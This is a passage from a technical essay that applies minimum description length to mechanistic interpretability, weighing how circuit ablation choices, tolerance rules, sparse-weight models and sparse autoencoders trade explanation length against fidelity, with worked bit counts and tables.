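- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

Of the seven earlier studies they compared, no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested published circuits. Wang and colleagues had obtained their 87% for the indirect-object circuit by mean-ablating nodes at specific token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, which matches the claimed circuit more closely, the median score rose well above 100%. Using activations from other prompts instead of mean activations lowered the scores, as did ablating at every position. Computing the percentage for each prompt before averaging gave much higher results than averaging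 first, and a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

Other circuits proved just as sensitive. With edge ablation, the docstring circuit did much better with mean values than with activations from corrupted prompts. For a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, a larger language model, that recalls which sport an athlete plays, corrupted activations brought accuracy down to 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three sports. The corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the ablation itself supplied a wrong answer. (The researchers who found that circuit were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, and had not claimed it was complete.)

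Miller and colleagues also explain why ACDC seemed to do badly with corrupted activations on tiny transformers that implement known programs. In one of these transformers, an edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting the edge to zero destroys that information, but replacing its activation with one from another prompt preserves it. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, which is right only when edges are set to zero. When Miller and colleagues graded the results against the edges needed under corrupted activations, ACDC and two other search methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

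Under MDL, the replacement values are part of the message, so the same edges with different values are different explanations, and correcting their errors can take different numbers of bits. This also suggests choosing the values that give the shortest total message. Optimal ablation comes close to this by learning constant replacement values that keep the error low, although the sender still has to transmit the constants.

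Circuit scores still depend on the kind of ablation used, even on standardised benchmarks. Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit with activations from fixed counterfactual prompts. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching, a fast gradient-based method, reached a CMD of 0.03 when it searched for circuits with the same kind of ablation and 0.29 when it searched with mean ablation. Random circuits scored 0.75. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hand-found indirect-object circuit had a normalised score of 0.956 under mean ablation, 0.644 with activations from other prompts and 0.906 under optimal ablation. A circuit found by an automated method scored 1.486 under mean ablation and 1.002 with activations from other prompts.

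The choice of ablation can also reverse which of two circuits looks better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, including altered versions of the known Greater-Than circuit. For that task, the better circuit was the one that more often answered new prompts correctly when activations from other prompts replaced those in the rest of the network. The worse circuit had the lower KL divergence, and so looked better, in 4.4% of pairs when KL divergence was measured with activations from other prompts and in 53.4% when it was measured with zeros. In the pairs that zero ablation reversed, the circuit with the lower KL divergence was correct less often, by 25.5 percentage points on average.

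For circuits found by four automated methods in pretrained language models, the circuit with the lower KL had lower answer agreement in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, even though both measurements used activations from other prompts. These reversals count less against KL than their frequency suggests. The average loss in answer agreement was only one or two percentage points, with 100 prompts for each measurement, so some reversals may be due to chance. KL also concerns the network's probabilities, while answer agreement concerns only its top answers, so a sender who has to transmit probabilities can reasonably prefer a different circuit from one who only has to transmit answers.

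A more basic mistake is to count the bits for one circuit and test another. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models and tested each in two ways. One test kept only the edges the search selected. The other kept all outgoing edges of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge. They describe this second test as the usual practice, and it gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher. A description that names only the selected edges cannot be credited with the higher accuracy, because the receiver would be running a smaller circuit.

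### The network's own mistakes

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether circuits reproduce the network's errors. On the indirect-object task under mean ablation, the circuit found by hand and three kinds of circuit found by automated methods agreed with GPT-2 small on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The automated methods all searched for circuits with a low KL divergence from the network's outputs, so using a proper code length did not prevent circuits from missing most of the errors.

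This is probably in part because GPT-2 small rarely makes mistakes on this task, and L(B|E) counts each kind of behaviour in proportion to how often it occurs. Zhang and colleagues extended the hand-found circuit with 63 attention heads at particular token positions, chosen from 3,574 candidates. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. That removes about 137 entries from the list of exceptions, but agreement on the correctly answered prompts fell by 0.41 percentage points, which adds about 106. The list is only about 31 entries shorter, which saves about 190 bits at roughly 6 bits each. Naming the 63 additions takes about 450 bits, so by this count the extension isn't worth including.

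If half of the 26,000 prompts were errors, the same rates would remove nearly 7,900 exceptions, and the extension would easily save more bits than it adds. Anyone who wants to explain the network's failures therefore has to include enough of them in the set of inputs. But the rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why a circuit reproduces them less often than correct answers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' other tests, errors made up 38% of the prompts used for the search, and the circuit still reproduced correct answers more often than wrong ones.

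### Charging for the steps in between

Two explanations can need the same number of bits to correct their errors but describe different computations. One program might add two-digit numbers by carrying, and another might look up each sum in a table. If the network always adds correctly, neither program needs any corrections, so L(B|E) cannot show which resembles the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which only requires matching outputs, from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to a model, over a given distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it specifies at each layer closely match the model's own. This is a definition of mechanistic fidelity, and it can be built into the message by making the receiver recover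 the intermediate values as well. If a₁, …, a_n are the values at the chosen internal steps, the total becomes

L(E) + Σ_i L(a_i | E, a₁, …, a_{i−1}) + L(B | E, a₁, …, a_n).

The receiver uses the explanation to predict the first value, the sender corrects it, and the receiver continues from the corrected value.

Suppose the network's activations record whether the units column produces a carry. An explanation that includes the carry predicts this value without any extra bits. The receiver can't predict it from the lookup table, so the sender has to supply it for every sum. With random digits, a carry occurs 45% of the time, so supplying it takes 0.99 bits per sum, or about 990 bits for 1,000 sums. A smaller network trained to imitate the original would need similar corrections wherever its hidden values fail to predict the original's.

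Deciding which internal values to include is difficult. Across GPT-2 small's 12 layers, the residual stream contains 9,216 numbers per token. Halving the typical error in all of them saves 9,216 bits per token, whereas stating an arbitrary output token takes only 15.6 bits. An explanation could therefore score best by predicting details of the activations that have no effect on the output. Layers may also be the wrong units because, as Gauderis and colleagues point out, a computation spread over several layers can sometimes fit into one. They require an explanation to contain enough detail to rebuild the function of each component it covers, to within an error ε per component. If ε is zero and the explanation covers every component, the rebuilt parts reproduce the whole network's behaviour. Otherwise, small errors can grow as they pass through later components.

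Matching activations doesn't prove that the network uses them as the explanation claims. A second part of MIB tests this by intervention. In 17 + 25, the units column produces a carry. Mueller and colleagues replace the activations thought to represent that carry with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the explanation is right, the network should now answer 32 instead of 42. With a method trained to find the carry in its activations, the language model Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answer in 65% of these tests at the best layer. MDL can include such tests by adding the network's outputs under intervention to B, so that every wrong prediction becomes another exception to list. Some methods for decomposing weights go further and look for the ablations that do the most damage.

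## Weighing simplicity against fidelity

Adding edges to a circuit lengthens the explanation and usually shortens the corrections. A researcher needs a rule for weighing these two lengths to decide when to stop adding edges. Interpretability researchers use three such rules, which can select different circuits from the same candidates.

### Three rules

If correcting explanation E takes an average of d(E) bits per prompt, then correcting it on N prompts takes N·d(E) bits, not counting the entropy of the network's own outputs.

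- **The sum:** minimise L(E) + N·d(E). This is the two-part description length.
- **The tolerance rule:** minimise L(E) among the explanations for which d(E) ≤ ε.
- **The weighted rule:** minimise L(E) + λ·d(E), where the researcher chooses the weight λ.

The sum is the weighted rule with λ = N, so a researcher who sets λ to 5,000 chooses the same explanations as a sender with 5,000 prompts to cover, however many prompts she tested.

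ACDC, the circuit search by Conmy and colleagues, works much like the weighted rule, with a threshold that sets how much an edge must improve fidelity to be kept. The right threshold depends on the number of prompts. For example, the 69th edge of the Greater-Than circuit adds about 29 bits to the description at c = 20, so a sender should keep it if it saves at least 0.029 bits per prompt over 1,000 prompts, or 0.00029 over 100,000.

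Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, combine a size penalty with a target loss. They search for a circuit by minimising the task loss plus a multiple of the number of components kept. They then adjust the number of components until the circuit just reaches the target loss, so the target determines the final circuit's size, while the penalty guides the search.

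### Two circuits and a growing number of prompts

Suppose circuit A has 68 edges and needs 0.20 bits of correction per prompt, while circuit B has 200 edges and needs 0.05. Both come from a graph of 32,000 edges. Naming the edges takes 697 bits for A and 1,747 for B. B's description is 1,050 bits longer but saves 0.15 bits on every prompt, so B has the shorter total beyond 1,050/0.15 = 7,000 prompts. In general, the longer and more accurate explanation wins beyond

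N* = (L(B) − L(A)) / (d(A) − d(B))

prompts. If it also takes c = 10 bits to describe what each edge does, the lengths become 1,377 and 3,747 bits, and N* rises to 15,800.

At c = 0 the whole network would beat both circuits, because naming every edge takes no bits. At c = 10 it takes 320,000 bits and makes no errors, which gives these totals:

| Prompts | Circuit A | Circuit B | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
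| 1,000 | 1,577 | 3,797 | 320,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,377 | 4,247 | 320,000 |
| 100,000 | 21,377 | 8,747 | 320,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 2,001,377 | 503,747 | 320,000 |

Beyond about 6.3 million prompts, the whole network gives a shorter total description than B. The sender states the explanation once but corrects its errors on every prompt, so as the number of prompts grows, increasingly detailed circuits give the shortest total. With enough prompts, correcting even a small persistent error takes more bits than lengthening the explanation to prevent it.

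The same arithmetic applies to networks that learn from data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) model a learner that minimises the length of a hypothesis plus N times its average KL divergence from the true distribution, where N is the number of training examples. With few examples, the learner relies on a simple cue. It switches to a more complex one when the better fit shortens the encoding of the data by more than the extra length of the hypothesis. They tested this on images of handwritten digits in which colour was an easy but unreliable cue and shape a harder but more reliable one. As the training set grew, real networks changed cues in the order the theory predicts.

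For a learner, N is the size of the training set. But a researcher can run a finished network on as many prompts as she likes, so she has to choose N. At c = 10, someone who prefers A can test 10,000 prompts and someone who prefers B can test 20,000. Each will get a sum that favours the explanation they prefer, although neither knows anything about the network that the other doesn't.

### The curve behind the rules

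A graph of each candidate explanation's length against its error shows how the rules are related. The length of the shortest explanation within each error limit traces a curve that falls as the limit rises. Information theorists call this a rate–distortion curve, and in lossy compression it gives the smallest file size for each permitted loss of quality.

The tolerance rule selects the lowest point on or to the left of a vertical line at ε. The weighted rule uses a sloping line, on which one unit of error counts as λ bits, and selects the first point the line touches as it moves up from below. Because the line is straight, this rule can never select a point that lies in a dent in the curve.

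Suppose a third circuit has 120 edges and an error of 0.15 bits per prompt. At c = 10 its length is about 2,335 bits. Its sum is lower than A's only beyond about 19,200 prompts, but B's sum is lower still beyond about 14,100, so minimising the sum never selects it. The tolerance rule selects it at ε = 0.16, because A's error is too high and B is longer. In classical rate–distortion theory the curve is convex, because a sender can use one code for part of a long message and another for the rest. This argument doesn't carry over to explanations of a single network, because mixing two circuits in this way would mean sending both.

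Kolmogorov proposed a version of the same curve in 1973 with the axes exchanged. His structure function sets a limit α on the length of the hypothesis and gives the fewest bits that then remain to be sent. For a string x, it is

h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α }.

Here each hypothesis is a set S of strings that contains x. K(S) is the length of the shortest program that describes S, and log₂|S| is the number of bits needed to single out x within S.

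The 100-bit string from the first worked example, which alternates except in two places, has a similar function in its small agreed language. A 1-bit hypothesis ("raw string") leaves 100 bits, and a 6-bit hypothesis ("repeat 01") leaves 21. To cover one of the exceptions, the hypothesis must repeat a 64-bit block, which makes it 78 bits long and leaves 14. Covering both takes a 96-bit hypothesis and leaves 7. The first five extra bits shorten the remainder by 79 bits, and the next 72 shorten it by only 7. The curve therefore has a sharp corner at "repeat 01", where the hypothesis and remainder have the lowest total length. In Kolmogorov's ideal version, the shortest hypothesis with the lowest total contains all the regularity in the string, and the remainder is noise. No program can find this hypothesis for every string.

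The two exceptions in that string may well be accidents, but a circuit's errors are systematic. They come from the parts of the network that the circuit leaves out, and they recur whenever a prompt activates those parts. With enough prompts, the errors form a regularity, and the description with the lowest total length moves towards the complete network or its shortest equivalent.

### Choosing a tolerance

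Gauderis and colleagues start from the two-part sum in their compositional framework, but they minimise only the length of the explanation, subject to a limit on the error that the user sets. Minimising the sum suits a statistician with noisy data, who cannot know how much of the data a hypothesis ought to fit. An interpretability researcher has an exact description of the network, so she can measure the error separately and decide how much to accept.

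The argument is convincing about noise in the network. But a researcher who searches thousands of edges on a limited set of prompts can still find a circuit that fits those prompts by luck. A tolerance doesn't prevent this unless she checks it on new prompts. Senthil Kumar did so for 96 circuits, each required to stay within 0.05 of the full graph's accuracy. On test prompts not used to select them, 91 still met the limit, and the other five missed it by a median of 0.009.

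The tolerance rule gives up the main attraction of MDL, because the choice of ε, rather than the number of bits, now determines how complex a hypothesis should be. At ε = 0.25 the better of the two original circuits is A, at ε = 0.10 it is B, and at ε = 0.01 neither qualifies. Errors within the limit also have no effect on the ranking. At ε = 0.20, a circuit with 68 edges and an error of 0.20 ranks above one with 69 edges and no errors, although almost any researcher would accept the extra edge.

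How much the choice of tolerance ε matters depends on the shape of the curve of accuracy against circuit size. Senthil Kumar found that accuracy often stays level while a search removes edge after edge, then collapses after a single cut. When this happens, a wide range of tolerances leads to roughly the same circuit. The possibility of collapse is also his reason for a fixed limit, since a weighted rule might allow it in return for a smaller circuit. On a smooth curve, the choice of ε affects which circuit is selected, so the most informative report gives the circuit's size at several tolerances.

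### Thousands of explanations that pass

Even with ε fixed at zero, many different explanations can qualify. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

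They first looked for circuits by running each candidate subgraph with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

Researchers started from two algorithms that compute XOR from simpler gates, then looked in a network for groups of neurons whose values matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect if changing those neurons always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so the test did not show which algorithm the network used or where.

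As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm. In a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

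Description length may not break such ties. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. Part of the reason is that small networks allow few different lengths. The XOR network has 18 connections, so at least five of its 85 circuits must have the same number of edges. The two algorithms are also equally long, at three gates each, if the language includes all two-input gates. One joins "not both" and "at least one" with "and", and the other joins "only the first" and "only the second" with "or".

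They also ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. In MDL terms, a lead of a few bits is weak evidence, since a small change to the agreed code could reverse it, but one of several hundred bits would be much harder to dismiss.

XOR is also an extreme case because it has so little behaviour to explain. Its complete table of outputs takes 4 bits, which is shorter than any of the 45,543 explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. Richer behaviour therefore rules out some candidates, but the 3,209 circuits in the digit network suggest that it may leave many. Any of them will do for predicting the network's outputs, but repairing the network is harder because different explanations point to different neurons.

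### The difficulty of finding the shortest circuit

All three rules require finding the best candidate, which is rarely possible. There are about 2^697 ways to choose 68 edges from 32,000, far too many to test.

For the general case, there is probably no cleverer method than testing every subset. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied whether a given multi-layer perceptron contains a circuit with at most k parts that reproduces the network's output. For a single input, this question is NP-complete, so an efficient method for answering it would also solve many famous problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. If the circuit has to work on all inputs, the question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which theorists believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means considering every input. The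 size of the smallest circuit is also hard to approximate, and counting the circuits that qualify is #P-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for counting problems.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues also identify a kind of circuit that can always be found efficiently, a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which works and has at least one part whose removal would make it fail. The method lists the network's parts in any order and tests how many, counted from the front, are enough. The whole list works and the empty list fails, so repeatedly halving the search range finds a point where adding one part makes the circuit work. For 32,000 parts this takes about 15 tests. But the resulting circuit may be almost as large as the network, since the method guarantees only that one part is necessary.

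In practice, the length of a published circuit is an upper bound on the shortest possible length. If one method returns a circuit with 100 edges and another returns one with 150, the difference may be due only to how the methods search. The bound is still useful because a short circuit shows that the behaviour has a short description, even if a shorter one exists.

For very small circuits, a researcher can check part of the claim exhaustively. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of the edges in 19 circuits of at most 13 edges, 5,952 subsets in all. Eleven of the circuits contained no smaller circuit that stayed within the tolerance. In the worst of the other eight, the search had kept 12 edges where 3 were enough. This test covers only subsets of the circuit already found, so a smaller one could exist elsewhere in the network. He also switched off each pair of edges in 48 circuits. In every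 circuit, including those with only three edges, at least one pair had a joint effect that differed from the sum of the two separate effects.

### Changing the network

If the shortest circuit in a network is too long to understand, researchers can look for a network with a shorter circuit. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

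Making most weights zero shortens the description of the entire network. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, specifying the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11.4 bits, and giving its value at 8 bits brings the total to 19.4. A dense network, with nearly all weights nonzero, needs 8,000 bits for the same thousand positions, roughly 400 times as many. This comparison overstates the saving, because a sparse network has to be much wider than a dense one to perform equally well.

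To measure the circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many components as possible while keeping the loss at a target, usually 0.15. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard, a loss of 0.15 means the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. At the same target, circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code.

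The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a single weight. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double quotation marks. A later attention head attends to the position where the first neuron is active and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The two neurons and the attention channels involved have 41 edges in total, so the nine-edge description covers what they do on this task but not what they do on other tasks.

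Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The short description therefore predicted behaviour outside the prompts used to find it, which is better evidence for it than a low loss on those prompts. That loss measures success at the task, not agreement with the network, so the target loss does not limit d(E).

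*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are interpretable on their own, far more than in dense models. A weight that has the same role everywhere needs only one description, however many circuits use it, whereas a weight in a dense network can contribute differently to many circuits.

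Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, for both training and use. For a fixed number of weights, making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

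A sparse model trained from scratch is also a different network from any that people already use. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second, similar test had a weaker effect. To explain the dense model with the sparse one, the sender would have to transmit the bridges as well.

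Senthil Kumar's method, Circuit Condensation, starts from an existing network and changes it less. Each round cuts the least important remaining edges, at first 30% of them. It then trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, so that the pruned network reproduces the original's output probabilities. The method keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 0.05 and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise it undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

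Across four tasks and eight language models, the condensed circuits had between 3 and 1,976 edges. In 30 of 32 cases, they were smaller than the circuits found by the strongest search on unchanged weights, by a factor of 8.1 on average and 316 at most. The same procedure without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so the reduction comes mainly from changing the weights. The reduction ranged from a factor of about 18 for indirect object identification to 2.7 for docstrings. In one of the two exceptions, condensation kept 1,877 edges, while the search on unchanged weights kept 798.

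The condensed circuits stay fairly close to the original networks, giving the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test prompts, with a median KL divergence of 0.215. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the divergence was 0.056, compared with 0.50 for a circuit of equal accuracy in the unchanged network. The condensed circuit for this task has 24 attention heads, while the ordinary search needed 61. It includes 17 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had described but omits three of the eight backup name movers, which saves bits on ordinary prompts but makes the circuit less complete in Wang and colleagues' sense.

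Perplexity on text the procedure had never used rose by a median of 9%, nearly twice the limit it enforced on its own test text. The edge counts also leave out the adapter, which a receiver who has only the original weights would need. Even the smallest possible adapter for one 768 × 768 matrix has 1,536 numbers, or about 12,000 bits at 8 bits each, while naming 68 edges in the same graph takes 426 bits.

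## Description length applied to features in activations

The explanations discussed so far use parts built into the network, such as attention heads and the edges between them. Built-in parts can be awkward units of explanation. For example, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains that these "polysemantic" neurons may arise because a network learns more features than a layer has dimensions. The features must then share neurons, which is called superposition.

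### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate these features again. Researchers train it on the activations of the network they want to understand. Its encoder turns an activation vector x, with d numbers, into D feature activations z₁, …, z_D, almost all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction v_i for each active feature:

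x̂ = b + Σ_i z_i v_i,

where b is a constant vector. The directions together form the dictionary, and D is usually much larger than d. The training loss, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out, adds the reconstruction error to a penalty that keeps most features at zero. With this method, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

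Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error and their L0, the average number of features active on one input. Neither measures whether the features mean anything. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls the training objective "only a substitute for the true goal of finding meaningful features". L0 also has a degenerate optimum, a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation in the dataset. This dictionary reconstructs the dataset perfectly with one active feature per input, but only by copying the data.

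In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) proposed replacing L0 with description length. In their setup, a sender transmits a network's activations at one layer by sending the decoder once and then the feature activations for each token. The receiver runs the decoder but does not have the inputs, unlike the receiver of a circuit. In the two-part code, the decoder is the hypothesis and the feature activations are part of the data. Ayonrinde and colleagues choose among SAEs by the tolerance rule, so the sender does not correct errors within ε.

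### The message for one token

If each nonzero activation takes B bits, the sender can name each active feature in log₂ D bits and then give its value. The message for one token then takes at most about

L0 (B + log₂ D)

bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this to a published SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small with L0 = 65 and D = 25,000. They set B to 7, which is 8-bit precision without the sign, since feature activations are never negative. Naming a feature takes 14.6 bits, so the total is 65 × 21.6 = 1,405 bits per token.

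They compared this with two extremes. One sends the activation's 768 numbers directly at 7 bits each, for a total of 5,376 bits. (The numbers can be negative, so 8 bits each, or 6,144 in total, would be fairer.) The other is a one-hot code, with a dictionary entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the dictionary has 50,257^128 entries, and naming one takes 1,999 bits.

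The published length for the one-hot code is 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999. When a reader asked about it, one of the researchers confirmed that they had multiplied the two numbers. The formula adds them, which gives 2,006 bits. That is still more than 1,405, as the reply pointed out, but the gap shrinks from 12,588 bits to 601.

| Code | Bits per token | Bits for the dictionary | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
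| SAE | 1,405 | 134 million | 7% of variance |
| Dense activations | 5,376 | 0 | none |
| One-hot | 2,006 | 5,376 per entry | none |

The bound for the SAE is loose because it specifies the active features in a particular order, which the receiver doesn't need. *BitSparse* (2026), a method for storing sparse activations compactly, gives a formula that avoids this. If a fraction ρ of the entries is zero, each entry takes

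h₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ)(d − 1)

bits on average, where d is now the number of bits in the storage format and h₂(ρ) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability ρ. For the GPT-2 SAE, this makes 652 bits to say which features are active and 455 for their values, or 1,107 in total.

### Whether the dictionary is free

The 1,405 bits don't include the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out because the sender transmits it only once, so its share per token shrinks as the dataset grows. This is reasonable for the GPT-2 example, where the decoder has 25,000 × 768 numbers, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits each. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with dense activations, so the total savings exceed the size of the decoder after about 34,000 tokens, or some 260 sequences of 128 tokens.

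The assumption matters more when two SAEs are close. Doubling the dictionary to 50,000 features adds another 134 million bits. If the wider SAE saved 10 bits per token, the sender would need 13 million tokens to offset them.

The assumption fails completely for the one-hot code. Each dictionary entry is a full activation of 5,376 bits, and if no sequence repeats, the receiver uses each entry only once. The sender therefore transmits every activation in full plus its index, so more data never offsets the bits needed to send the dictionary.

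The SAE is preferable to the one-hot code only if the description length includes the dictionary. The figure of 2,006 bits assumes that every dictionary entry has an equally long codeword, but an activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so activations early in a sequence can have shorter codewords. Identifying those tokens takes about 1,007 bits on average over 128 positions, which is less than the SAE needs under either formula.

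### The price of the missing variance

The SAE explains 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison somewhat unfair. According to rate–distortion theory, encoding a Gaussian number with an error of 7% of its variance takes at least ½ log₂(1/0.07) = 1.9 bits. As a rough estimate, the 768 numbers of a dense activation would take about 1,470 bits at that tolerance instead of 5,376.

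This estimate treats the numbers as independent and equally variable. Correlations between them would lower it, and a practical code that rounds each number separately would raise it. But most of the apparent fourfold compression comes from allowing the SAE to make errors. At equal error, the SAE's 1,405 or 1,107 bits are only a modest improvement on the dense code, if at all.

### Reading features one at a time

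Compression alone doesn't make an explanation readable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement they call independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a set of feature activations, then

e(z) ≈ Σ_i e(z_i).

A person should be able to understand each feature separately and then add the meanings together, as with the adjectives in "big blue bouncy ball". If the meaning of one feature depended on which others were active, a person studying a dictionary of 25,000 features would have to consider 312 million pairs, as well as larger combinations. An SAE's decoder meets this requirement because it only adds directions together.

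A more powerful decoder could greatly shorten the message. GPT-2's activations depend only on the text, so a receiver whose decoder contained GPT-2 itself could rebuild them exactly from the tokens, at 15.6 bits each. Sending GPT-2 would take a billion bits, but the savings over the SAE would offset that in under a million tokens. The shortest description of the activations would then be the network and its input, which independent additivity excludes.

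The requirement also determines how to count the bits. If people read each feature separately, the sender should code each one separately, so that the lengths add up. The shortest average code for feature i has the length of its entropy, and the message takes

Σ_i H(p_i), with H(p_i) = −Σ_α p_i(α) log₂ p_i(α),

where p_i(α) is the probability that feature i has the rounded value α. Common features then take fewer bits to report than rare ones, and a feature that is only ever on or off takes at most one bit.

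Entropy can also distinguish between descriptions with the same L0. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions f₁, f₂ and f₂ − f₁. The same vector can be written as f₁ + f₂ or as 2f₁ + (f₂ − f₁), and both descriptions use two features and reconstruct it exactly. If the coefficient of f₁ is usually 1 and rarely 2, and the other two features are equally common, the first description takes fewer bits to encode.

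### Choosing an SAE for handwritten digits

With the entropy in place of the bound, Ayonrinde and colleagues select an SAE in five steps:

1. Set a tolerance for the loss, which can be the reconstruction error or, for a language model, the loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations.
2. Train several SAEs of different widths and sparsities that meet the tolerance.
3. Round the feature activations more and more coarsely, until further rounding would break the tolerance.
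4. Compute the entropy of each feature's rounded activations and add them up.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

They tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. All their SAEs reached a mean squared test error of about 0.0150. Rounding each nonzero activation to about 5 bits changed the error by only 0.0001, about as much as it varied between SAEs.

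Narrow dictionaries needed many active features per image, so most of the message consisted of their values. These features were small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. Very wide dictionaries needed few active features, but specifying which ones were active took many bits, and the features resembled whole digits from the training set. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest message, and its features looked like longer pen strokes that several digits could share.

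This is encouraging, since strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, but the researchers judged the features by eye, on a dataset where almost anyone could have guessed what good features look like. MNIST is also small enough that leaving the decoder out of the description length is questionable. It has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so at 5 bits per number, every additional 1,000 features would add about 65 bits per image. Counting those bits would move the optimum towards narrower dictionaries.

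A year earlier, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* had reported a similar minimum. It suggested defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". The researchers generated sparse vectors, projected them into 32 dimensions and used dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes SAEs, to recover the originals. For each solution, they estimated the total information in the feature activations and the dictionary. When they plotted this total against the reconstruction error, the curve "bounced" at the dictionary size that matched the true number of features. Solutions of that size gave the best combinations of information and error, and also matched the true features best.

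The researchers asked readers to treat this result as preliminary, but thought that a bounce in real data would be significant evidence for "real features". A smooth minimum like the one on MNIST seems to be weaker evidence than that. As a dictionary widens, naming a feature takes more bits but fewer features are active, and the sum of a rising and a falling term often has a minimum at some intermediate width. A sharp corner at the same width for several tolerances would be more persuasive.

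### When splitting a feature saves bits

As dictionaries grow, SAEs tend to replace one feature with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues take two examples from *Towards Monosemanticity*. In one, a feature for mathematical terminology in a small dictionary split into features for topics such as quantifiers and category theory. In the other, dozens of features all represented the letter P in different contexts. The first kind of splitting adds useful detail, while the second mostly lowers the sparsity penalty.

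Their toy model has two yes/no properties, A and B, each with its own direction. An SAE with two features activates both features when both properties are present. An SAE with three features has one for "A only", one for "B only" and one for "both", whose direction is the sum of the other two. The two SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well, but the three-feature SAE never has more than one feature active, so its L0 is lower if A and B ever occur together.

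The number of bits depends on how often that happens. In the table, A and B each occur on 10% of inputs.

| A and B together | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 9% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.938 | 0.598 |

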